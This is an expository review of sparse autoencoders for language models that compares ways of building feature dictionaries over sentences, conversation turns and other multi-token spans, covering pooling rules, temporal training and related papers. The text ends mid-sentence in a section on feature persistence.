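# Decomposing sentences, functions and other multi-token spans into interpretable features

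## What a feature dictionary is and what it takes as its unit

A feature dictionary is a large set of directions that researchers extract from a neural network's internal activity, hoping that each one represents a single recognisable property of the input. For language models, most dictionaries come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn to reconstruct each of the larger model's internal vectors from a few directions. A standard SAE works on one token at a time. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model processes as one position. Many properties, such as the tone of a reply, a mistake in a step of reasoning or what a function in a program does, belong to longer runs of tokens, called spans. Since 2024, several groups have built dictionaries that take a whole span as their unit, using quite different methods.

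### Tokens, activations and neurons

A language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, partly through attention, which brings in information from earlier positions. After the last layer, the model uses each vector to predict the next token. Researchers call the vector at one position and one layer an activation. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) worked with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model whose activations hold 3,584 numbers each. A 300-token reply produces 300 of these activations at every layer.

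Reading the numbers in these vectors one by one reveals little. Some of the vectors consist of the outputs of neurons, the network's elementary units, and a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper proposes superposition as the explanation. This is the hypothesis that a model represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, meaning its own combination of neurons. A space with many dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, and their small overlaps cause little interference because only a few properties are present at once. Each neuron would then take part in many directions and so respond to unrelated things.

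### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE approximates an activation $x$ as a weighted sum of directions from its dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature on this input, and $b$ is a constant offset. The list of strengths is the sparse code, and nearly all its entries are zero. To compute it, the encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU function):

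$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The decoder then multiplies the code by a second matrix, whose columns are the feature directions, and adds the offset back to get the reconstruction $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f(x) + b$. The dictionary usually has far more features than the activation has numbers. For example, Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features.

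Nobody tells the SAE which features to find. Training adjusts the two matrices to make a loss small over a very large sample of activations, eight billion of them in that first study. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who took the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, minimised the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|_2$$

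The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and is weighted by $\lambda$. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without some pressure toward sparsity, an SAE could reproduce its input without disentangling anything. The factor $\|d_i\|_2$ prevents the SAE from reducing the penalty just by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate. The largest of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the dictionary's training data contained only text.

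The L1 penalty pushes down every strength, including those that an accurate reconstruction needs. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps the $n \times k$ largest strengths in a batch of $n$ activations and sets the rest to zero. Each activation therefore gets $k$ features on average, but in the paper's trained SAE some inputs used a single feature and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so the code of one input no longer depends on the other inputs in its batch. At equal sparsity, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations of two small models better than a rule that gives every input exactly $k$ features.

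The quota applies to each input the SAE receives, so the number of active features depends on the choice of unit. Der and colleagues set $k$ to 128. A conversation turn of 250 tokens then has about 32,000 active features at a single layer if each token is an input, and about 128 if the whole turn is one input.

### Scoring the reconstruction

The raw squared error means little by itself, because activations differ in scale from model to model and from layer to layer. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) therefore divides it by the error of a trivial baseline that always predicts the mean activation $\mu$:

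$$\text{normalised error} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mu\|^2}$$

One minus this number is the fraction of variance explained. A perfect SAE scores 1 and the trivial baseline scores 0; the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet reached at least 0.65. Der and colleagues divide by $\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2$ instead. Since $\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2$ equals $\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mu\|^2 + \|\mu\|^2$, their normalised error is never higher than the other version for the same SAE, and it is much lower when the mean activation is large. The same normalised error can therefore reflect different reconstruction quality in different papers.

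### What a feature responds to and what it does

The features in a trained dictionary have no labels. To describe a feature, researchers usually collect the texts on which it is strongest and ask a language model what those texts have in common. Der and colleagues gave Claude the top 25 examples for each feature. Shu and colleagues also describe an output-based method, in which researchers compare the feature's direction with the model's vocabulary and list the words that match it best.

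The usual check gives a second language model the description and asks it to sort fresh examples into those that activate the feature and those that do not. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) ran this check in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* and warned that both writing the descriptions and judging the examples are very noisy. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate roughly a thousand activating examples for each of several features. The strongest examples fitted the descriptions well, but the weaker ones were less closely related, such as other San Francisco landmarks for the Golden Gate feature. They had more trouble measuring whether a feature activates whenever a text fits its description. A feature labelled "backtracking" could be right each time it activates strongly and still miss most of the backtracking in a corpus.

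A probe tests what information activations or sparse codes carry. It is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to predict a label from them. Bhalla and colleagues used probes on exam questions to predict the question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech, sometimes restricting the probe to as few as one feature. They compared an ordinary BatchTopK SAE with their own temporal SAE, which is trained to encourage similar strengths on adjacent tokens in a fifth of its features. On Gemma 2 2B, the ordinary SAE explained 76% of the variance and the temporal SAE 75%, but the probes predicted the question's subject considerably better from the temporal SAE. So reconstruction scores don't measure how much meaning is easy to find in a dictionary's codes. Probes are also limited, because they can find information that the model doesn't use.

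Steering addresses that second problem. The experimenter changes a feature's strength while the model runs, typically by adding its direction to the activations, and watches the output. Bricken and colleagues saw early that such tests were needed, because an SAE learns from activations alone and a feature could reflect a pattern in the training text that plays no part in the model's computation. When they set a feature for Arabic script to zero, the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse, which is evidence that the model used this feature. Strong steering can also make the output incoherent. Bhalla and colleagues had a language model grade each output for the intended concept and for coherence, and found that features from standard SAEs often drove the model into repeating one token.

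### Why the unit is in question

In training, a token-level SAE treats every position as a separate sample, as if the tokens came from unrelated texts. But attention has already mixed earlier context into each activation. Der and colleagues cite work that found summary information about a sentence in the activation at its closing full stop, and information about a person or place at the last token of a long name. A token-level SAE can therefore learn features of a passage, and some of its features are quite abstract. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, for example, included features for security flaws in code and for deception.

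Many other features track particular words or punctuation. Bhalla and colleagues quote two descriptions from a public dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences" and "Sentence endings or periods". In another public dictionary they list more than fifty features for the word "the". Der and colleagues fed a token-level SAE a 351-token outline of a blog post on car safety, an example they picked by hand because it made a good contrast. The leading features included "The word 'design' and its inflected forms" but none for cars. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate for one token-level BatchTopK dictionary. Of 1,000 features drawn at random, 17.2% counted as high-level, meaning that at least six of ten strongly activating passages, all from different documents, shared a stable concept that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could account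 for.

The loss partly explains this. Der and colleagues argue that much of an activation has to encode the token's position and what is likely to come next, and the SAE must reproduce all of that at every position from a limited number of features. Because "the" is common, a feature for it lowers the error on a large share of the samples. A feature for the argument of a paragraph may lower the error only slightly on each token, and nothing in the loss reflects that this reduction recurs across the paragraph.

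A practical problem is that a feature may track a surface cue, a word or format that often accompanies a concept, instead of the concept. Wang and colleagues give the example of backtracking in reasoning, where a model drops one approach and tries another. The word "wait" is a frequent cue, but a sentence can propose turning back from a blocked route without using it, and a request to wait by the entrance involves no backtracking. A larger unit might help, or it might yield features for passages that contain many "waits". For any span-level dictionary, it is uncertain whether the features track concepts or surface cues, whether they describe the whole span or just one part of it, and whether they correspond to anything the language model uses.

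### Ways to give a span one code

The most conservative method keeps the token-level SAE, encodes each token, and pools the codes by mean, sum or maximum. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), a study of training data selection, takes the mean and maximum over a problem's prompt and over its solution, then concatenates the four results. Pooling can only combine features that the SAE learned from single tokens. It also doesn't determine which rule to use. A sum favours features that stay active throughout, while a maximum favours any feature with one sharp peak. The pooled code is no longer very sparse, so Der and colleagues kept only the 128 largest sums.

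Alternatively, one can average first and encode afterwards. For a span $T$ with $|T|$ tokens, the SAE receives

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

and learns to reconstruct $\bar{x}$. The two orders give different codes, because the encoder discards weak responses and so does not commute with averaging. Nor can an existing token-level SAE simply take over the job. On their own measure, Der and colleagues found a normalised error of 0.355 when they fed averages to a token-level SAE, against 0.097 for one that had trained on averages. The open point is what the average retains. It weights a comma and a key term equally, it loses the order of the tokens, and the model may never compute anything that resembles it.

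A third method takes the activation at one chosen position and relies on the model to have summarised the span there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, split a model's written reasoning into steps at a delimiter token and trained a small SAE, with 2,048 features, on the activations at those delimiters. These activations are vectors the model actually produces. But the method needs evidence that the step's content has collected at the delimiter, and the activation there also carries traces of everything before the step and preparation for the next token.

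The last option uses a separate encoder. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, train a small language model to read a reasoning step together with the steps before it. They turn the model's final vector into a sparse code, from which a decoder must reconstruct the step. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) starts from embeddings, single vectors that a dedicated model assigns to whole texts, here astronomy and computer science papers. Such a code covers the whole span by construction, but its features belong first to the encoder and may not match those of the model that wrote the text.

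All of these methods also require someone to decide where a span starts and stops. Chat software marks conversation turns exactly, and a programming language's grammar does the same for functions, although one function can contain another. Sentences and reasoning steps have less clear boundaries. Yang and colleagues cut at punctuation or line breaks, which can fall in the middle of a thought, while Wang and colleagues use fixed-length chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, regardless of where the edges fall. Spans also vary widely in length. The turns in Der and colleagues' training data averaged about 170 tokens, but they later encoded documents of up to 32,000 tokens as single spans. Averaging preserves most of the wording of a five-token span but very little of a long document's, so the same method can filter a short reply and a report differently.

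## The view that tokens should stay the unit

One way to avoid the losses of averaging is to encode every token with the SAE before merging anything. The dictionary still describes single tokens, and the description of the span comes from the token codes.

The main argument for keeping tokens as the unit is that the model itself computes an activation at each token position, which the next layer takes as input and attention at later positions can use. Researchers can therefore test a token-level feature directly by changing its strength at the positions where it is active. They would need to show that the model computes an average over a paragraph before treating that average the same way. Token-level features also make descriptions easier to check. If a feature labeled "sarcasm" fires in a 300-token reply, a reader can look up the words where it fired and judge whether the label fits. A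 single strength for the whole reply doesn't show which words to check.

Keeping tokens as the unit is also practical, because dictionaries are expensive to train and good ones for single tokens already exist. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) reused an existing dictionary and most of its feature descriptions. They also point out that the dictionary's model can serve as a "reader" of any document, including text it didn't write, so one dictionary is enough to compare the replies of ten different chatbots.

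### Sum, mean and maximum

Pooling turns the token codes of a span $T$ into one code. For feature $i$, the three common rules are

$$F_i^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t \in T} f_i(x_t), \qquad F_i^{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} f_i(x_t), \qquad F_i^{\max} = \max_{t \in T} f_i(x_t)$$

Suppose a guest writes a 200-token complaint to a hotel. A feature for travel has strength 1 at every token, and a feature for legal threats has strength 20 at one token and 0 everywhere else. Travel ranks first by sum (200 to 20) and by mean (1 to 0.1), but the legal threat ranks first by maximum (20 to 1). Describing the text as either about travel or a legal threat is defensible, and the choice depends on what the analyst wants to find.

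Sum and mean always rank the features of one span in the same order. They differ only between spans: a complaint twice as long, with the same density of travel talk, has twice the sum and the same mean. The mean has another useful property. Because the decoder is linear, decoding the mean code gives exactly the average of the token reconstructions:

$$W_{\text{dec}}\,F^{\text{mean}} + b = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\hat{x}_t$$

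A max-pooled code has no such interpretation, since it combines strengths from different positions and matches no actual activation. It is closer to a list of the features that fired somewhere in the text. None of the pooling rules preserves the order in which features fired, so an apology followed by a refusal can get the same pooled code as a refusal followed by an apology, unless the token features reflect what came earlier.

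### A toolkit that uses the maximum

Jiang and colleagues use the checklist property to analyse large collections of text. They read the text with Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE from the company Goodfire, which was trained on chat conversations. The SAE has 65,536 features, 61,521 of which came with descriptions. For each document, they record each feature's maximum activation across its tokens. All the documents are shorter than 2,048 tokens.

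To find out how two collections differ, they compare the share of documents in which each feature is active. They first tested this on film descriptions from different genres and replies in different tones, where they already knew the difference. GPT-5 rated how well the top five features matched the true difference, giving 1 for the same property, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average rating was 0.75 for films and 0.8 for tones. They then compared Grok-4's replies to 1,000 chat prompts with those of nine other leading models of the time. The largest differences were that Grok-4 more often clarified ambiguities (by 20 percentage points) and invited further interaction (by 46 points).

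The competing method gave pairs of replies to a language model, asked it to propose differences, and then summarised or clustered the proposals. A separate judge model checked how often each proposed property occurred. On average, the hypotheses from the SAE showed larger verified differences. In the comparisons among many models, the SAE method used 3.5 million language-model tokens, against 25.3 million and 27.5 million for the two versions of the competing method. With only two models to compare, it used about half as many tokens as the competing method. The SAE method also relies on language models, using one to rewrite the descriptions of the 200 leading features and another to summarise them.

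The same codes can reveal properties that occur together, without anyone naming the properties in advance. Jiang and colleagues took 10,000 examples from the data used to train Tulu-3, an open model. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the replies. The documents showed that many replies to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 had learned to write it, mostly when a problem had several parts and a named character, and sometimes even when the problem was about programming. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a differently tuned model of the same family, never wrote it. Maximum pooling suits this kind of search because the phrase takes up only a few tokens of a long solution, and a mean would nearly erase it. Going from the pooled code back to the exact words is also an example of the traceability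 that defenders of token-level features have in mind.

The results on clustering are less clear. Jiang and colleagues grouped 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems using only the 500 SAE features whose descriptions came closest to "step by step reasoning". These features grouped the solutions by how the reasoning was presented, whereas ordinary text embeddings grouped them by topic, such as money or time. One SAE cluster used "First" and "Then", another used connectives like "so" and "since", and a third went straight through the calculations. When a language model had to reassign solutions using only the cluster descriptions, it correctly reassigned 55% to 75% of each SAE cluster and 42% to 98% of each embedding cluster. The SAE clusters may also reflect different transition words rather than different ways of reasoning.

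In retrieval, the method did well on queries about what a text is like rather than what it is about. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding returned a text that discussed loops, while the pooled codes returned one that kept repeating itself. Over six collections of 10,000 texts each, the pooled codes generally matched or beat the alternatives. They did best on chat replies and other data similar to the SAE's training text, and combining them with the strongest embedding method beat either alone. Jiang and colleagues list how features are aggregated among the choices that still need refinement, so these results support pooled codes in general more than taking the maximum in particular.

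### Classification with summed codes

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, summed the codes over all tokens instead, then set every feature with a total above 1 to 1 and the rest to 0. They used the public Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and trained only a logistic regression on top. They also tested what they call max pooling, which keeps the 20 or 50 strongest features of each token before the sum and is different from taking a maximum across tokens.

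The tasks included detecting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), harmful requests and toxic comments in several languages. One baseline used weighted word counts, and the other used the same kind of classifier trained on the model's activation at the last token. Gallifant and colleagues scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Classifiers using features from the 9-billion-parameter models averaged above 0.85, and middle layers did slightly better than early or late ones. The summed, binarised codes beat both baselines. Keeping only the strongest features per token could do slightly better on some tasks, but required extra computation.

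The advantage is much smaller in the detailed toxicity results, where Gallifant and colleagues compare SAE codes with raw activations at three layers of two models, on original and translated comments. The SAE codes scored higher in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower in four and the same in one, and the scores never differed by more than 0.014. At the late layer of the base model, ten well-chosen features reached 0.79 on the original comments, compared with 0.766 for the full code. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the SAE codes drew on every token while the raw activations came only from the last one. Testing a classifier on averaged raw activations would separate the benefit of the dictionary from the benefit of using the whole text.

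Another experiment supports using a separate reader model. Gallifant and colleagues predicted whether the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter model would answer a factual question correctly. Features from the 2-billion-parameter model worked nearly as well for this as the larger model's own, and sometimes better. The researchers present this as a way to monitor strong models with weaker ones. A more modest interpretation is that the features mostly describe the question and any accompanying text, which both models read. The F1 score was above 0.8 when the prompt contained the right background text, and dropped by about 20% when the researchers replaced it with misleading text.

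Even with one code per token, getting one code per word can require a choice about pooling, because tokenizers often split words into several pieces. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, looked for nouns, verbs and other word classes in the SAE codes of Llama-3-8B. When a word had several pieces, they used the code of the first one. They reasoned that the word's identity first becomes available to the model there, and that averaging in the later pieces might dilute the signal. But a model that processes text from left to right has not yet processed the rest of the word at that point, and Der and colleagues cite evidence on long names that favours the last piece.

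Bondielli and colleagues also found that word classes did not correspond to single features. They needed a group of features to account for 95% of the words in a class, and the size of the group varied widely between classes. If a class as basic as "verb" is spread over a group, a list of the strongest individual features can leave out properties of a span that only a combination of features represents.

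### Training for continuity

Pooling leaves the dictionary unchanged, but a more ambitious version of the view changes SAE training so that some token features behave like properties of a passage.

A feature that means "this text is French" is equally true at every token of a French letter. A standard SAE has to encode this fact again at each token, and each time the feature either adds to the sparsity penalty or takes up one of the few available places. Most of this is redundant, since texts rarely change language from one word to the next. The repetition favours features for short stretches of text. It can also make features flicker, so that the French feature is active at a token where it improves reconstruction enough to justify its use and inactive at the next, although the letter is still in French. Feature descriptions tend to hide this, because they name what the strongest passages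 have in common and don't explain the pattern of firing within each passage. An encoder with access to earlier tokens could instead record the language once, when it becomes clear, and treat it as still true until something changes. The risk is that such an encoder does complicated computations of its own, which then also need interpreting.

Bhalla and colleagues take a smaller step with their temporal SAE, which still encodes each token alone but is trained by comparing neighbouring tokens. They assume that an activation $x_t$ combines high-level information $h_t$, such as topic or intent, with low-level information $l_t$, such as the grammatical form of the current word. They also assume that high-level information stays nearly constant within a text, so $h_t \approx h_{t'}$ for any two of its tokens. Finally, they assume that high-level information alone is enough to reconstruct the activation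 to within some error $\epsilon$, and that low-level information supplies the rest.

The architecture follows from this. Of about 16,000 features, the first 20% are high-level and the other 80% low-level. The loss contains two reconstruction errors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \|x_t - \hat{x}_t^{\text{high}}\|_2^2 + \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|_2^2$$

The first reconstruction uses only the high-level features and the second uses all of them. This much already exists in Matryoshka SAEs, in which a smaller part of the dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself. The new element is a contrastive loss. Training draws $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens from different texts. If $z_t^{(i)}$ is the high-level code of the later token in pair $i$, and $s$ is the cosine similarity between two codes, one half of the loss is

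$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

and the other half is the same with the two tokens exchanged. The loss is low when a token's high-level code resembles that of its actual predecessor and differs from the codes of tokens in other texts. The comparison with other texts is important, because otherwise the high-level features could become identical everywhere. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced this loss with a simple penalty on the distance between neighbours, the accuracy of their probes on Pythia-160m, a small open model, fell by 0.07 for the subject of an exam question and by 0.10 for which question a token came from.

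To measure smoothness, they took each active feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation, and averaged this over features and texts. A lower average means steadier features.

| Model | Dictionary | Variance explained | Smoothness, all features | Smoothness, high-level part | Smoothness, low-level part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | Temporal | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
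| Pythia-160m | Matryoshka | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Pythia-160m | BatchTopK | 0.95 | 0.13 | – | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | Temporal | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.13 | – | – |

The training sorts the features so that the steady ones collect in the high-level part of the dictionary and the jumpy ones in the low-level part, which is useful to someone who wants to read only the steady ones. It makes reconstruction only slightly worse and barely changes how smooth the dictionary is as a whole. Feature descriptions did not become more accurate. On Gemma the three dictionaries all scored 0.83, and on Pythia the temporal SAE scored 0.81 against 0.85 for BatchTopK.

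In probes on the last 20 tokens of each exam question, the temporal SAE predicted the subject better than both other dictionaries on both models. It also identified the question better, with little or no loss on parts of speech. Texts from Wikipedia and a web corpus gave the same pattern. The result for identifying the question deserves less weight than the result for the subject, because the contrastive loss rewards codes that tell one text from another. In a further variant on Pythia, Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random one from up to about 25 positions back. Accuracy rose by 0.11 on identifying the question, but fell by 0.10 on parts of speech and by 0.02 on the subject. The codes got better at recognising a text without getting better at capturing its topic, because anything that stays constant satisfies the loss, including a format or a recurring turn of phrase.

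Bhalla and colleagues also joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, the Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm* and a question on abstract algebra into one text. The temporal SAE's eight most active features changed clearly at the boundaries between the pieces. They did not have to mark these boundaries beforehand, which is an advantage over methods that require the analyst to divide the text first.

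Temporal features gave the best combinations of coherence and success in steering tests of 30 features at strengths from 10 to 15,000. At high strength, a temporal feature for medical case reports still produced a plausible report on a 42-year-old smoker, while its Matryoshka counterpart produced a string of digits. One of the competing dictionaries, a public one, had more specific feature descriptions, which makes success harder to achieve when a model grades the output against the exact description.

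### Separating what the context predicts

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, trace the trouble with standard SAEs to a statistical assumption in the loss. In the Bayesian interpretation of sparse coding, the reconstruction error measures how well a code fits the data, and the sparsity penalty $R$ expresses how plausible the code was beforehand. The penalty for a whole text is the sum of the penalties at its tokens. A sum of penalties corresponds to a product of probabilities:

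$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(-\lambda R(z_t)\big)$$

where $z_t$ is the code at token $t$. A product of this form means that the codes are independent, so the features at one token have no bearing on which features are plausible at the next. It also means that the first token and the five-hundredth should need about the same number of features.

Activations from two language models contradicted both assumptions. The estimated number of dimensions in the activations grew steadily with position in the text, and a combination of the preceding 500 activations accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the next one. Lubana and colleagues also prove that if an SAE reconstructs well with no more features per token than the data locally has dimensions, some nearly identical activations must get different sets of features. This offers a geometric explanation for flickering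 and suggests that flickering gets worse further into a text. Even with the independence assumption, a standard SAE can still give similar codes to similar neighbours, but its loss doesn't encourage this.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a predictable and a novel part:

$$x_t \approx D\,(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t})$$

Here $D$ is the dictionary. A small attention layer compares the current token with the earlier ones and combines their codes into the predictable code $z_{p,t}$. The method subtracts $D z_{p,t}$ from the activation $x_t$, and an ordinary sparse encoder turns the remainder into the novel code $z_{n,t}$. The attention layer and the encoder train together to reconstruct $x_t$, but only the novel code has to be sparse. The independence assumption then applies only to what is new at each token, though Lubana and colleagues concede that it may be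 false there too.

On Gemma 2 2B, the normalised error was close to a BatchTopK SAE's (0.139 against 0.152 on stories, 0.139 for both on web text, and 0.152 against 0.149 on code). The predictable part made up 74% to 80% of the reconstruction by size. The novel part explained most of the variance, since it contains what changes from token to token.

Several experiments then tested whether the predictable part follows larger units. In 50 stories that GPT-5 wrote with clear boundaries between events, two tokens from the same event had much more similar predictable codes than two tokens from different events. Both kinds of pair had little similarity in their novel codes or their standard SAE codes. Standard SAEs tended to group tokens by word, such as different instances of "and". In 1,000 conversations, the predictable codes separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and changed gradually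 over a turn. This test used activations from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, although the method was trained only on the base version.

The evidence from garden-path sentences is harder to interpret. In a sentence like "The old man the boat", the reader first takes "man" for a noun and then rereads it as a verb. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarities between the predictable codes of subject, verb and object were nearly the same in both versions, while those of the other codes varied a lot. They take this as a sign that the predictable code keeps the correct parse available, but a code that ignored the difference between the two kinds of sentence would give the same result.

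Only one experiment intervened on the model. The prompt was a long sequence of words produced by a random walk on a small graph, with a word such as "apple" or "car" at each node. Given enough of the walk, the model starts to predict neighbours of the current word in the graph. Lubana and colleagues replaced the representation of the last token with that of another node, and checked whether the predictions moved to that node's neighbours. This worked for four of nine nodes with the predictable codes, and for none with the other codes. The researchers call for more such tests before anyone makes claims about mechanisms.

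A larger obstacle to using this method for span-level features is that the predictable code is dense, and Lubana and colleagues interpreted it through similarities between tokens, not through named features. They collected examples and descriptions only for the novel features, which look much like those of an ordinary SAE. The method therefore gives a short list of concepts only for the novel part, which mostly tracks individual words, and not for the predictable part, which tracks events and speakers. The results also depended on the layer, and in a late layer of a Llama model the novel part accounted for most of the reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context the model no longer needs, and that the assumptions of standard SAEs may be right there.

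### Long spans and scattered features

However the dictionary trains, a pooled code gets fuller as the span gets longer. With the fixed threshold that Gallifant and colleagues applied to their sums, every additional token can switch more features on. The maximum has a similar weakness. Suppose a feature fires by mistake on one token in a thousand, independently each time. The chance of at least one mistake in a span of $n$ tokens is

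$$1 - 0.999^{\,n}$$

which is about 5% for 50 tokens and 63% for 1,000. Real errors aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate the trend. But they show why a comparison between a terse chatbot and a talkative one can turn up many differences that come from length alone. A judge model that confirms each property won't remove the problem, because longer replies really do contain more things.

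Taking the mean doesn't fully remove the effect of length either. Bhalla and colleagues used mean-pooled codes to compare preferred and rejected replies in a dataset of human judgements about harmful requests. Some features that were stronger in rejected replies made sense, such as those for crime and violence. Others were for legal and formal language, transition words, quotations and the word "the". The rejected replies were longer, averaging 49 tokens against 38. Raters had often preferred a short, irrelevant answer to a long, harmful one, and longer answers contain more formal language and quotations per token as well as in total. The features reflected a real bias in the dataset, but someone had to read the replies to understand it.

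If a feature for sarcasm fires at only 5 of the 200 tokens in a sarcastic reply, taking the mean shrinks its strength to a fortieth of its typical value at those tokens, and the feature may drop out of the description. Taking the maximum keeps it at full strength, but gives the same result for a reply with a single sarcastic remark, so it can't distinguish a passing detail from the character of the whole text. Temporal training should help because it encourages features to stay active throughout the reply, which makes them stand out in the mean. But it does this for only a fifth of the dictionary, with a single division into high-level and low-level features. Bhalla and colleagues suggest adding levels for sentences, paragraphs and books, which would need more memory and computation.

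When Bhalla and colleagues spliced unrelated texts together, some features from earlier pieces stayed active in later ones. They take this as a sign that the model itself retains past context, in which case the SAE represents the activation correctly. A pooled code for one conversation turn can therefore include features of the previous turn. Encoding the turn in isolation would keep them out, but it would also remove the context needed to understand a reply like "yes, do it".

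## The view that a span should be averaged before it is decomposed

One alternative to decomposing each token and pooling the resulting features is to average the span's activations first and decompose the average. Pooling cannot recover a property that is too weak at every token to appear in the sparse code. Averaging the activations preserves the strength of a property that persists through the span and weakens one that is present at a single token.

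### What averaging keeps and what it shrinks

Take a span of ten tokens that share one feature, such as plant biology, at strength 1. Each token also has a feature of its own at strength 3. If $u$ is the direction of the shared feature and $v_t$ the direction of the feature that belongs only to token $t$, each activation is

$$x_t = u + 3v_t$$

Assume that all these directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, and that a code may contain only one feature. Encoding a token with its own feature leaves a squared error of 1, while encoding it with the shared feature leaves 9. A token-level SAE therefore uses the token's own feature all ten times, which accounts for 90% of the squared length of every activation. The sum of the ten codes contains the ten token features but not the shared feature, plant biology.

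Averaging the activations first gives

$$\bar{x} = u + 0.3\,(v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_{10})$$

After averaging, the shared feature still has strength 1, but each token's own feature has fallen to 0.3. Choosing the shared feature leaves an error of 0.9, against 1.81 for any of the others, so it is the one feature selected for the code. This code accounts for only 53% of the squared length of its vector, a worse reconstruction than the token codes achieved, but it contains the feature that all ten tokens share.

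The example depends on a tight limit on features, since two per token would have been enough to include plant biology. Real SAEs allow dozens or hundreds of features per token, but real activations also contain many more properties than those in the example. How often an SAE leaves out a broad property at every token is an empirical question.

Averaging can weaken important features in the same way. Suppose one of the ten tokens is the "not" in "the scan did not show a tumour", and it has a feature for negation. Averaging reduces that feature from 3 to 0.3, although the negation reverses the meaning of the sentence. The average preserves the negation well only if the model has already passed it on to later tokens, so that several activations carry it.

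The result also depends on the span's length. In a span of $n$ tokens, each token's own feature averages $3/n$, while the shared feature stays at 1. With two tokens, the token features average 1.5 and rank above the shared feature. With three they tie with it, and with four or more they rank below it. A feature's average over the span is its mean strength where it is active times the share of tokens on which it is active. A feature at strength 30 on one token in ten therefore averages 3 and ranks above a feature at strength 1 on all ten. Averaging favours persistent features only when the brief ones aren't too strong.

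Der and colleagues make the argument in terms of signal processing, treating the activations across a span as a signal that changes from token to token. Topic and style should vary slowly, and details of wording should vary fast. The mean acts as a low-pass filter, which keeps slow variation and reduces fast variation. In the example, the token-specific part of each activation has length 3, and averaging reduces it to $3/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.95. With 170 tokens, roughly the average length of a turn in their training data, it would be 0.23.

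### How long features last

The filter argument assumes that the properties of interest do persist. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on ordinary token-level SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. For each feature $j$ they computed $p_j^{(t)}$, the component of the activation at token $t$ along the feature's direction, and asked how much of it remained $\tau$ tokens after the feature had been active:

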